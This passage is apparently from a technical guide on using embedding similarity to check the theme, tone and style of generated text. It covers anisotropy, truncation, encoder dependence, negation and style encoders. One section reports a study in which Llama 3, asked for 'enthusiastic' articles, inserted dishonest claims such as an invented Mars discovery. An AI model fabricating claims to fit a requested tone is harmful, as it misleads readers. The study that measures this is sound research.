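| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 | 0.34 |
| BERT-base | No | 0.549 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 | None (lowest possible score 0.99) |

A common part of this simple kind does little damage. The score b + (1 − b)t still rises with t, so the ranking of the texts stays the same and the user only needs a higher threshold. The ranking suffers when a few dimensions have large values that also vary from text to text for reasons unrelated to meaning. Suppose the first number in each of these vectors is of that sort:

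reference (8, 2, 1), text A (3, 2, 1), text B (8, 1, 2).

Text A has the two numbers that matter in the same order as the reference, and text B has them reversed. But B has the higher cosine similarity to the reference, 0.99 compared with 0.93 for A, because the first number dominates the sum. A rank-based formula avoids this by replacing each number with its position in order of size. A's rank correlation with the reference is 1, because their numbers are in the same order, and B's is 0.5.

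Researchers call an encoder anisotropic if its embeddings crowd into a narrow part of the space or vary mainly along a few directions. Parupudi uses the word in the second sense, and tested when anisotropy makes cosine a poor choice. An encoder counted as anisotropic if one dimension held more than 1 per cent of all the variance. The tests covered 19 encoders, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and seven collections of short sentence pairs. Three collections had graded similarity ratings, two had labels for paraphrases and two had labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. For each encoder and collection, Parupudi scored the pairs with 19 formulas, including cosine and a rank-based one, and compared the resulting rankings with the ratings or labels.

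| Average rank correlation with the labels | 9 crowded encoders | 10 well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Rank-based formula | 0.377 | 0.602 |
| Cosine after removal of the ten strongest directions | 0.417 | 0.588 |

No formula beat cosine by a useful amount on the well-spread encoders, but on the crowded ones the best alternative beat it in 87 per cent of encoder-collection pairs. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41 per cent of its variance in a single dimension. The bottom row is evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem. Removing them also eliminated 87 per cent of the alternatives' lead, compared with 10 per cent for removing ten random directions. On well-spread encoders, removing the dominant directions made results slightly worse, so they seem to carry some meaning there.

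Training on cosine usually spreads the embeddings out, but E5-Mistral's are crowded despite such training, and multilingual BERT's are well spread without it. Embeddings can also be well spread when the baseline similarity is high. In E5-large, random pairs average almost 0.7, yet the variance is well spread and cosine ranks pairs as well as any other formula.

It is better to start with a well-spread encoder than to correct a crowded one with the rank-based formula, which recovers about a fifth of the gap between the two groups. Parupudi tested only short, mostly English texts, and none of the seven collections is about tone or style.

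### Common words

Word frequency can also distort the score. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) showed this for BERT's contextual word vectors. BERT is now old, but the result is relevant to BERTScore, which compares token vectors by cosine.

One study used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, with expert labels for whether the word means the same in both. "Avoid" has the same meaning in "avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball", but "carry" has different meanings when a person carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. The best similarity threshold on the training examples was 0.8, which gave the right answer for 66 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. It was much too strict for common words. In the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, people had marked 54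 per cent as having the same meaning, but only 25 per cent reached 0.8.

Frequent words tend to have more senses, but the effect remained when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses. They suggest a geometric cause. The team embedded ten uses of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball that contained each word's ten vectors. The ball tended to be larger for more frequent words (its size had a 0.62 correlation with the logarithm of frequency). If the uses of a common word lie further apart, more pairs of them score below any fixed similarity threshold.

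A simple correction for frequency helped little. On a second dataset, with similarity ratings from 1 to 10, cosine alone explained 44.3 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6 per cent. The study does not show whether sentence encoders trained on cosine have the same problem.

### Text beyond the limit

An encoder accepts a limited number of tokens, and the software normally drops the rest. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) lists the default limits of five encoders that researchers have used to evaluate generated text. In *RankGen* (2022), a paper on ranking generated text, 70 to 80 English words came to 120 to 130 tokens, a ratio that can be used to convert tokens to words. Encoders split words differently, so the last column is approximate.

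| Encoder | Default limit in tokens | Words, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| stsb-roberta-base-v2 | 75 | 45 |
| paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 128 | 75 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, sentence-t5-base, sentence-t5-xl | 256 | 150 |

Even the 100-word sea story is too long for two of these encoders. If the crew dance for the first 60 words and drown in the last 40, an encoder with a limit of 75 tokens gives the story the same embedding as one with the same first 60 words and a cheerful ending. No choice of reference, axis or threshold can separate the two stories, because the text about the drowning is cut off before encoding.

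An encoder ignores any text past its token limit, which is easy to overlook because the software still returns a score. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) used stsb-roberta-base-v2 to compare real texts with artificial ones meant to replace private data. Hu and colleagues worked on the same problem with scientific abstracts of about 300 tokens and clinical notes of about 450. At its default limit, stsb-roberta-base-v2 would process a quarter of an average abstract and a sixth of an average note. Hu and colleagues chose encoders with a limit of 512 tokens, enough for about 95 per cent of the abstracts. A user can split longer texts into pieces, then embed and check each one separately, which also shows where the tone changes.

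Length also affects the comparison for texts below the limit. The evidence comes from MAUVE, which uses embeddings to compare two whole collections of texts. *TEncDM* (2024) reports that one version of its text generator got a low MAUVE score even though its texts were not worse. The paper attributes the low score largely to a difference in length between those texts and the human ones. *RankGen* reports that shorter generated texts get higher scores, so it keeps the texts from all the methods it compares to about the same length.

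*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), a longer study of the measure, also found that scores fall as generated texts get longer, but treats this as a strength. It argues that a good measure should give long texts lower scores because those from the models it tested tended to drift off topic. Both accounts can be right, and a single score doesn't show whether a text has become worse or is merely longer than its reference. Cutting the texts in both collections to the same length removes that doubt, but the score then ignores how the texts end.

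### The same texts under another encoder

Several researchers have computed MAUVE scores for the same texts with more than one encoder, and their results also show how much the score depends on the encoder. *KnowledgeSG* (2024) compares seven ways of generating artificial conversations between doctors and patients, and measures how closely each collection resembles the real one. Here are three of the seven, with their ranks in brackets. KnowledgeSG is the paper's own method. In Self-Instruct, a model generates new examples on its own, and in the third method, its prompt includes some real conversations.

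| Method | paraphrase-MiniLM-L6-v2 | A second sentence encoder | all-MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeSG | 0.91 (1st) | 0.96 (1st) | 0.93 (1st) |
| Self-Instruct | 0.72 (5th) | 0.92 (3rd) | 0.68 (7th) |
| Real examples in the prompt | 0.70 (7th) | 0.72 (7th) | 0.85 (3rd) |

*KnowledgeSG* describes the rankings as consistent, but of the seven methods, only the winner and the one in sixth place kept the same rank each time. Chance may explain some of the changes. In *RankGen*, five runs with the same model and settings gave scores from 0.76 to 0.80. Self-Instruct's score in *KnowledgeSG* changed by 0.24, several times that range.

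Hu and colleagues scored one collection of artificial text with several encoders, and the weaker ones, including stsb-roberta-base-v2 and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gave higher scores than the stronger Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They conclude that weak encoders inflate the score by missing differences between real and artificial text. This is plausible, but the weaker encoders also have short default input limits, so truncation may explain part of the result.

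*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, by contrast, ranked the outputs of various language models and settings under different embeddings and found that the rankings agreed closely. The ranking from the usual GPT-2 embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the one from RoBERTa, 0.97 with Grover (a model trained on news) and 0.99 with plain averages of GloVe vectors. The rankings differed in small ways, for example on whether the largest GPT-2 model wrote better news than the next largest.

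These results can be reconciled by looking at how much the texts differed. The outputs in that study varied enormously in quality. For the largest GPT-2 model, MAUVE ranged from 0.02 with the worst way of choosing words to 0.94 with the best. Almost any encoder can rank such texts correctly. The seven collections of medical conversations were much closer together, so the choice of encoder mattered. A check on tone or theme is more like the medical comparison, because the texts it has to separate are mostly fluent and on the subject.

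Agreement between encoders also doesn't prove that they capture everything a reader would notice. Averaged GloVe vectors gave nearly the same ranking as GPT-2 and agreed slightly better with human judgments of how human-like the texts were. But they ignore word order, so shuffling the words in every text leaves the MAUVE score unchanged with GloVe, while it changes the score with GPT-2 embeddings.

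A MAUVE score, like a cosine similarity, is hard to interpret on its own because it also depends on settings such as sample size and the number of clusters. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial data that protects privacy, warns that MAUVE scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable, although the rankings hold. It recommends several runs with fresh samples of a fixed size. Hu and colleagues say that sorting the embeddings into fewer clusters raises the score.

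### What follows for thresholds

A similarity threshold is only valid for the encoder it was set with. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.6 with all-MiniLM-L6, where random pairs of texts average 0.02, and later switches to E5-large, where they average 0.70. The check now passes a typical unrelated text. The switch causes no error, and the scores may even look better. A newer version of the same encoder can shift the scores in the same way.

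The absolute values of similarity scores carry little information on their own. Parupudi rescaled each formula's scores without changing their order, fitting the rescaling to labelled pairs. The formulas had differed widely in how far their scores lay from the labels, and the rescaling reduced that spread to about a twentieth of its original size. The scores can be interpreted after such a rescaling, or by using a threshold fitted to labelled examples.

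The kind of text matters because it changes what the texts share. If a developer checks only sea stories, the sea becomes part of c. The cheerful story at (3, 1, 0) and the gloomy one at (3, −1, 0) had a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (3, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which have a cosine of −1. The baseline for these stories has to come from other sea stories, because one from random web sentences would be far too low. Encoders also rank some kinds of pair much better than others. In Parupudi's tests, the well-spread encoders had an average correlation of 0.59 with the labels on question pairs from Quora, but only 0.24 on PAWS, a collection built by scrambling words so that sentences can look alike but differ in meaning.

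Developers should also tune a similarity threshold on texts about as long as the ones they will check. If they tune a tone check on 100-word stories with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, each embedding covers a whole story. If they then run the check on 2,000-word chapters at the default input limit, each embedding covers only about the first 150 words.

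## How well does similarity detect theme and tone?

Similarity works best for theme. General-purpose encoders learn mostly from pairs of texts on the same subject, and the tests that developers use to compare encoders also reward matching by subject. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the rating scale for one of these tests, STSB, in which people rated pairs of sentences for similarity. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scale gives a pair 0 if the sentences are on different topics, 0.2 if they share only a topic, 0.4 if they also share some details, and 1 if they mean the same. Much of the scale depends on subject matter, and none of it measures mood. Cosines from eight recent general-purpose encoders had an average correlation of 0.87 with the human ratings.

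### Sorting texts by subject

A user who wants to detect a theme but has no example texts can compare each text with a description of the theme. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested this on 22 English datasets covering topics, sentiment, emotions and intentions (such as what a bank customer wants). An embedding model embeds the text and each possible label, then picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the text's. None of the 38 models in the study received labelled examples from these datasets. The texts ranged from spoken commands of about 8 tokens to film reviews of nearly 300, and each dataset had between 2 and 77 labels.

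Other kinds of model in the study process the text and labels together, which takes more computation. They include language models and rerankers, which search engines use to sort results. Aarab scored all of them by macro F1. For each label, this combines how often the model was right when it chose that label with the share of the label's texts that it found, using the same formula as BERTScore, 2PR / (P + R). It then averages these scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

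The best model, a reranker with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.72. Language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached up to 0.67 and were particularly good at detecting topics. Strong embedding models such as GTE-large-en-v1.5 closed much of the gap, and Aarab found that they offered the best balance of accuracy and speed. Embedding models gained less from increased size than rerankers and language models.

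These averages are only a rough guide to theme, because just four of the eleven datasets in the topic group label texts by subject. Those four consist of one set of news stories, one of forum questions and two of political texts, one of which has 56 labels. Most of the others label whether a comment is insulting, obscene, threatening or otherwise offensive, which is closer to tone.

Choosing the best label is also easier than checking for a single theme, because it needs no threshold. Anything that raises a text's similarity to all the labels equally cancels out. A checker can compare labels too, by adding rivals to "a story about the sea", such as "a story about an office" and "a story about a family", and passing the text only if it is most similar to the sea label. The result then depends on the rivals, so a story about crossing a desert might pass if none of the other labels suits it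 better.

### Mentioning a subject and having it as a theme

News sections and forum categories reflect what a text is mainly about, so they rarely test whether similarity can distinguish a theme from a mere mention. This distinction matters in fiction. For example, a story might follow a couple discussing their divorce on a ferry, with waves and gulls on every page. The theme is the marriage and the sea is the setting, but an encoder will probably place the story near other sea stories. A story about loneliness may never use that word or any similar one.

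There is some evidence that similarity depends mainly on what a text mentions. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied encoders that embed pictures and texts in the same space, so that people can search for photos with words. Changing "and" to "or" in a search for two objects altered the order of the results about as little as a trivial rewording, while replacing one of the objects altered it much more. The score for a search with two objects was close to the average of the scores for each object alone, whichever word connected them.

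In a long text, a checker can tell a passing mention from a main subject by scoring each passage separately. One reference to the sea in a story about an office should give one high score among many low ones. But this doesn't help with the ferry story, where the sea is in every passage. Whether that story should pass depends on whether the request was for a story "set at sea" or "about the sea", and a similarity score distinguishes the two poorly.

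### Why opposites lie close together

Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites share most of their contexts. A train, a runner or an internet connection, for example, can be fast or slow. Many pairs of opposites therefore get similar vectors. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) compared the cosines between synonyms with those between antonyms in four sets of word vectors, and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily.

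Words for moods have the same problem. Music, rooms, letters and people can all be cheerful or gloomy. A text's similarity to the word "cheerful" may partly measure how much the text is about moods, so a gloomy text could score well. This may be why Grand and colleagues got weak results when they used only one end of a scale.

Sentence encoders take context into account and react to opposites, but not strongly. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) had a language model write sentences built around 1,200 different words and then change those sentences in various ways. They measured the angle between the embeddings of each original sentence and its changed version. A larger angle means lower similarity. An angle of 18° corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95, and 43° to about 0.73. The table gives the average angles for two sentence encoders,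 SBERT and SimCSE, and for vectors taken from the language model LLaMA 3.

| Change to the sentence | SBERT | SimCSE | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1° | 9.4° | 12.4° |
| Some or all words put in a different order | 19.5° | 15.0° | 38.3° |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2° | 21.0° | 17.0° |
| A negation added | 38.5° | 26.8° | 21.8° |
| The whole sentence paraphrased | 42.6° | 26.2° | 27.2° |

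All three models moved a sentence's embedding further when a word was replaced with an antonym than with a synonym, so meaning has some effect. But SBERT and LLaMA 3 moved the embedding further for a paraphrase, which should keep the meaning, than for a negation, and SimCSE moved it about equally for both. A paraphrase changes many words while a negation changes only one or two, and the number of changed words seems to matter more than the change in meaning. With SBERT, a similarity threshold loose enough to accept the average paraphrase also accepts the average negation.

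### One "not"

Cao tested negation on more encoders and on sentences written by people. A program negated the first sentence of each pair in STSB, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white." Cao then compared how similar the original sentence was to its negation and to the other sentence in its pair.

When people had rated the partner as very different (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer to the original sentence in 99 per cent of cases, as expected, since it was at least on the same subject. The negation was closer in 52 per cent of cases with partners rated 0.6 to 0.8, and in 23 per cent with partners rated 0.8 to 1, which are close to paraphrases. Cao concludes that the encoders score a sentence and its negation as roughly similar in meaning, much as a person would rate two sentences that agree except for something important.

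One pair is the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", whose similarity people rated at 0.96. Cao tried nine encoders on this example. Eight rated the first headline as more similar to its own negation than to the second headline, and the ninth gave both comparisons the same score.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with an encoder called SONAR. A 44-word sentence from US government regulations says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. This is only one sentence, but it fits the pattern in the larger studies, since the harmless change added two words and the reversal added one.

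Earlier encoders had the same problem. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, tested six early models on 13 negated pairs, 7 pairs with antonyms and 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. Every model gave the contradictory pairs a higher average similarity than the highly similar ones. For the model that otherwise agreed best with the experts, the averages were 0.93 for negation, 0.97 for antonyms and 0.65 for the highly similar pairs. The test was tiny and all six models are obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

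Tests that change only one word, such as by adding "not", are a hard case for a tone check. A gloomy story usually differs from a cheerful one in dozens of words and in what happens, so their embeddings are more likely to differ. The test results apply more directly to short texts, such as one-line replies and reviews, and to stories whose mood depends on one sentence.

### Is the information missing or outweighed?

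Most of the evidence suggests that embeddings contain information about mood and negation, but that other things outweigh it in the cosine. In that case, a better formula can help. If the encoder had discarded the information entirely, no choice of reference or formula could recover it.

Cao's correction leaves the encoder unchanged and only gives some dimensions more weight. It needs training examples that consist of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. The cosine is a sum over dimensions, so the difference between the two similarities is also a sum:

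cos(T, P) − cos(T, N) = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_D.

A dimension with a positive v helps to place the paraphrase above the negation. Cao averages each v over the training examples, divides the averages by the largest one, and gives dimension k a weight proportional to

exp(a · v̄ₖ),

where v̄ₖ is the scaled average and a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 2, the most helpful dimension gets about seven times the weight of one that makes no difference on average. The weights multiply the numbers in each embedding before the cosine is computed. In the invented sea stories, tripling the mood number would lower the cosine between the cheerful and the gloomy one from 0.8 to 0.

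Cao tested the correction in two ways. In the simple test, the encoder had to choose between a paraphrase and a plain negation. The harder test, called SemAntoNeg, had three candidates that mixed negations with antonyms. For a sentence like "The road is not safe", the right choice would be "The road is dangerous" and a wrong one "The road is not dangerous". The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Random guessing would get 50 per cent in the simple test and 33 per cent in the harder one.

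| Encoders | Simple test | Simple test, reweighted | Harder test | Harder test, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight recent general-purpose encoders (average) | 77 | 82 | 59 | 74 |
| Two older sentence encoders (average) | 73 | 76 | 34 | 45 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, built on a language model | – | – | 82 | 87 |

On the harder test, 200 training examples were enough for these gains, and 1,000 added little more. However, the weights are rather specific to the test they were trained on. When Cao applied the weights from the simple test to the harder one, the eight recent encoders improved by only about 2 percentage points. The correction for simple negation also lowered the encoders' correlation with the human similarity ratings from 0.87 to 0.86, so Cao recommends the original embeddings for tasks that depend on topic.

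Reweighting adds no information to an embedding, so the gains must come from information that was already there. After reweighting, the average encoder still got about a quarter of the harder questions wrong. The embeddings may lack the information needed to answer those questions, or they may contain it in a form that one weight per dimension can't bring out.

SONAR gives more direct evidence because its decoder turns embeddings back into text. Kersting and colleagues took two restaurant reviews, one calling the food terrible and the service slow and the other praising both, and decoded several points on the straight line between their embeddings. The points at the ends decoded to the right verdicts, and the middle point decoded to excellent food with slow service. So the embeddings of these short sentences must have contained the verdicts, even though the same encoder gave a sentence and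 its negation a cosine similarity of 0.98. This was an informal check on a few pairs of sentences.

Encoders for pictures and text show how such information can be present and still have almost no effect. Alshehri and colleagues tested the encoder CLIP with searches for an object, such as "a dog", and for its absence, such as "no dog". When the search was for the object, a picture with it scored higher than one without it 88 per cent of the time. Searching for its absence should have reversed the order, but the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and a picture without the object scored higher only about 11 per cent of the time.

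CLIP's text embeddings contained a signal for "not". Alshehri and colleagues subtracted each object's vector from the vector for its negation. The differences pointed in similar directions for different objects, with a cosine of 0.62. Used alone as a score, the difference ranked a picture without the object above one with it 70 per cent of the time. The plain similarity score failed because the part of the embedding that represented the object was much stronger than the rest. Strengthening the rest raised the success rate for simple negation from 12 to about 66 per cent. This did not work for "neither A nor B", where the rest of the embedding gave higher scores to pictures that contained the objects.

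Fine-tuning helped little. In five versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained further to handle negation or sentence structure, a picture without the object ranked first at most 19 per cent of the time. Ranking pictures by how strongly they matched "dog" and then reversing the order outside the encoder worked 89 per cent of the time.

We shouldn't expect the same numbers from text encoders, because a text can contain a "not" that matches the one in the search, which a photo can't. The explanation does seem to apply to text, since Cao's weights also uncovered a signal that the plain cosine had hidden. The remedy applies only in part. If a user wants a story without ghosts, it is probably safer to embed "a story about ghosts" and reject the texts that score high than to embed "a story without ghosts". But this only helps when the negation is in the request, not when it is in the text,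 as in "nobody on board was happy".

### What an axis or a trained classifier recovers

An axis score benefits from the closeness of opposites. If "fast" and "slow" share most of their contexts, subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share and leaves the difference in speed. Semantic projection and SemAxis, both from 2018, rely on this subtraction. OpenAI's check on food reviews does too, since the food affects a review's similarity to both descriptions and subtracting one similarity from the other largely cancels that effect.

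Developers can make an axis for almost any scale with two describable ends. The writing app in *Getting creative with embeddings* also has a concrete-to-abstract axis. Its developer's impression from early trials, which is not a measurement, was that this axis and the sad-to-happy one both worked quite well.

With labelled examples, a user can train a linear classifier instead. Logistic regression, the most common kind, computes the probability that a text with embedding e has the property as

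p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b))).

The term w · e is an axis score, and b sets the threshold. For a simple axis, the direction w is the difference between two averages, while logistic regression adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

This matters when the examples are unbalanced. Suppose each review has just two numbers. The first is 2 for books and −2 for kitchen goods, and the second is 1 for praise and −1 for complaints. The positive examples are three reviews of books and one of a kitchen tool, and the negative ones are one review of a book and three of kitchen tools. The averages and the axis are

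positive: (1, 1)

negative: (−1, −1)

axis: (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2).

On this axis, a complaint about a book at (2, −1) scores 4 − 2 = 2, and praise for a kitchen tool at (−2, 1) scores −4 + 2 = −2. It ranks the complaint as more positive than the praise because most of the positive examples were about books. Logistic regression can avoid this mistake. The direction (0, 1) separates all eight examples correctly, and the one praised kitchen tool and the one criticised book are enough to lead training towards it. If every positive example had been about a book and every negative one about a kitchen tool, logistic regression couldn't have told sentiment from topic either.

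Samenko and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers to label real reviews as positive or negative. They used FastText word vectors, which are simpler than a sentence encoder's output. They then added a second set of vectors from a small network they had trained on about 65,000 word pairs to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

| Reviews | FastText vectors | With the antonym vectors added |
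|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Films (Cornell) | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Books | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DVDs | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Electronics | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen goods | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The network's only input was the original word vectors, so the improvement is more evidence that they contained information about opposites in a form that was hard to use. Samenko and colleagues also tested this directly by having a more flexible classifier decide whether two words were synonyms or antonyms, using test words that had not appeared in training. Its accuracy was 0.73 with the original FastText vectors and 0.88 with the new ones. Some of the remaining errors came from questionable labels, such as "mother" and "father" being marked as synonyms. Others were real mistakes, such as "ceiling" and "floor", which the network still placed close together.

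OpenAI's review check used no training examples and still did better than any of these sentiment classifiers, with error rates of 4 and 5 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the reviews were different and OpenAI had left out the lukewarm ones, but a modern encoder with two well-chosen descriptions is a reasonable starting point for sentiment.

According to Aarab, MTEB, the usual collection of tests for comparing encoders, measures classification by training a linear classifier on labelled examples. A high sentiment score on MTEB therefore means that a trained classifier can detect sentiment from the embeddings, but cosine similarity to a cheerful reference text may still miss it.

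Sentiment is also one of the easier kinds of tone to detect, because reviewers usually say whether they liked a product. A story can be wistful, menacing or ironic without stating it, so good results on reviews are only weak evidence that similarity can detect tone in such stories.

### What people mean by a tone word

Even a perfect measure of tone would need a definition of that tone, and a word like "enthusiastic" can be read in different ways. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for cases where language models interpret such words in ways people don't expect.

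Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, wrote articles, letters, memos and similar texts on many topics, with and without a tone word in the request. GPT-4 compared the versions. Asking for an "enthusiastic" text made Llama 3's version more dishonest than the neutral one 97 per cent of the time. For example, an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope contained the claim that the telescope had found water vapour on Mars, possibly a sign of life. Asking for a "humorous" text made Llama 3's version more inaccurate every time, and asking for a "witty" one made Mistral's more disrespectful 98 per cent of the time.

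These are extreme cases, because Jones and colleagues searched for them. They computed a vector for the effect of each of 132 phrases on a model's output and picked out pairs with a very high cosine similarity, at least 0.98 for Llama 3. They then kept only the pairs where three human annotators agreed that they would not expect one phrase to produce the other's effect. In a random sample of 30 such pairs for Llama 3, the side effect appeared in 80 per cent of comparisons on average, compared with 48 per cent for pairs chosen only because people found them unexpected.

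The study is about models that write, but encoders also learn the meaning of tone words from ordinary text, where "enthusiastic" may often occur near exaggeration. If an encoder places the two close together, a check against the word "enthusiastic" will pass the article about Mars and may even score it higher than an honest one. Example texts are safer than a single word here because the user can choose ones that are both enthusiastic and accurate, and use exaggerated ones as examples of what to avoid.

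People also disagree with each other. Jones and colleagues had three annotators repeat 200 of GPT-4's comparisons, and all three gave the same answer in 75 per cent of them. GPT-4 matched 97 per cent of these unanimous answers. If the annotators split two to one on the rest, two annotators agreed, on average, on about 83 per cent of the comparisons (75 plus a third of 25). A tone check that agrees with one person's labels 83 per cent of the time would then be about as good as asking a second person. A developer who aims much higher should test the check on cases where several people agree.

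## How well does similarity detect style?

Style is the way something is said, whatever the subject, and general-purpose encoders respond mostly to the subject. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compared two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* covers crime, politics and many other subjects in a single ironic style. The paper measured how widely the embeddings of 73 texts from each book spread out. Fénéon's texts spread more widely with 9 of 12 models in French and 11 of 12 in English translation, so a change of subject usually moved the embeddings further than a change of style.

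Style had some effect. When GPT-4o rewrote Fénéon's reports in Queneau's many styles, the embeddings from every model spread out further. The study is small, and it measures distances on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, which distorts those distances, so the sizes of the differences mean little.

### Subject gives the author away

To train an encoder for style, researchers need some pairs of texts that are similar in style and some that are different. Few texts have style labels, but many websites record who wrote each text, so most researchers assume that two texts by the same person are similar in style and that two texts by different people are not. Deciding whether two texts have the same author is called authorship verification.

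However, people tend to keep to their subjects. Somebody who posts about sailing may well do so again, so a network can match the two posts by their topic. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much this shortcut matters. They trained encoders on 210,000 triplets of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Each triplet had a first post, a second by the same author and a third by somebody else, and the encoders learned to place the first closer to the second than to the third.

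They made three versions, which differed only in whether the third post came from anywhere in the collection, from the same forum as the first post, or from the same conversation. The table gives the percentage of new triplets in which each version picked the right author. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Third post in training | Test: from anywhere | Test: same forum | Test: same conversation |
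|---|---|---|---|
| From anywhere | 77 | 65 | 59 |
| Same forum | 72 | 70 | 68 |
| Same conversation | 70 | 69 | 68 |

The first version has the best score in the table, but its score drops 18 points when the two candidates come from the same conversation. Much of what it had learned was subject matter. The third version does about equally well on all three tests. A high score for recognising authors is therefore weak evidence that an encoder recognises style, unless the test controls for subject matter.

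### A style test, and a harder one

STEL, a test from 2021, uses pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles. Here is an invented example:

- A1: "gonna be rough out there today"
- A2: "Conditions at sea will be rough today."
- S1: "The captain apologises for the delay."
- S2: "captain says sorry were late"

The encoder has to match each A sentence with the S sentence in the same style, so the correct pairs are A1 with S2 and A2 with S1. It can't match them by content, because both A sentences are about the weather and both S sentences are about the delay.

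Wegmann and colleagues made a harder version called STEL-or-Content. They replace the S sentence that matches A2 in style, here S1, with A2 itself. The test is then whether the encoder places A1 closer to S2, which has the same style but different content, or to A2, which has the same content but a different style.

A simplified model shows why the second test is so much harder. Suppose each embedding has a content part of length c and one number for style, which is s for informal sentences and −s for formal ones. Suppose also that the content parts for the weather and the delay are at right angles. The dot products are then

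STEL, right matching: A1 · S2 + A2 · S1 = s² + s² = 2s²

STEL, wrong matching: A1 · S1 + A2 · S2 = −s² − s² = −2s²

STEL-or-Content, right choice: A1 · S2 = s²

STEL-or-Content, wrong choice: A1 · A2 = c² − s².

All four embeddings have the same length, so the cosines come out in the same order. The encoder passes STEL if s is not zero. It passes STEL-or-Content only if s² is greater than c² − s², which means style must make up more than a third of the embedding's squared length.

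RoBERTa, a language model with no special training on style, scored 80 per cent on STEL and 5 per cent on STEL-or-Content. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test. RoBERTa's embeddings therefore contain information about style, but content nearly always outweighs it. Comparing stories with a sample of Mark Twain's prose may well be more like STEL-or-Content, because a Twain-like story about an office should score higher than a plain one about a Mississippi steamboat.

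Neither score is enough on its own. An encoder could do well on STEL-or-Content just by avoiding texts with the same content, so Wegmann and colleagues advise reading it alongside other tests. Some items may also have the wrong answer, because S2 is always less formal than S1 but may not be closer to A1 in formality than A2 is. Wegmann and colleagues expect such cases to be uncommon.

### Three ways to train a style embedding

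LUAR, from 2021, takes the simplest approach. It is trained to treat texts by the same Reddit author as similar and texts by different authors as different, according to *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026). This training does not prevent LUAR from relying on subject matter when it compares texts.

Wegmann and colleagues trained the CISR encoder on sets of three posts. The second post is a random one by the same author as the first, and in 27 per cent of cases it comes from the same conversation. The third is by a different author and always comes from the same conversation as the first, so a shared subject is more likely to suggest the wrong author than the right one. Later papers describe CISR as learning from texts by one author on different topics, but the original method doesn't require the topics to differ. The content can still give clues about authorship. For example,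 if one post mentions "my husband" and another in the same conversation mentions "my wife", they probably have different authors.

To see what CISR had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted about 15,000 posts into seven groups by their embeddings. Two posts by the same author fell into the same group 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random groups of the same sizes. The posts in some groups had obvious features in common. In one group, 97 per cent of the posts had no punctuation at the end. In another, 90 per cent used a form of apostrophe that was rare in the other groups (curly and straight apostrophes are different characters). In a third, 72 per cent contained line breaks.

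These features help identify people on Reddit, but most readers wouldn't consider the shape of an apostrophe part of Twain's style. If the reference comes from an e-book with curly apostrophes and the language model writes straight ones, the score may drop for that reason alone. It makes sense to convert both texts to the same characters and layout before comparing them, especially if the score will be used as a training signal.

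The third approach is to create texts specifically for training. In *STYLEDISTANCE*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) chose 40 features of style, such as contractions, long words, sarcasm and the active voice. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same content, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. Annotators judged a sample of the sentences, and 92 per cent of their judgments matched the intended label, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

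A triplet for the active voice might look like this:

- anchor: "I adored the leather bag."
- similar: "I saw what the heat had done to the crops."
- different: "The leather bag was adored by me."

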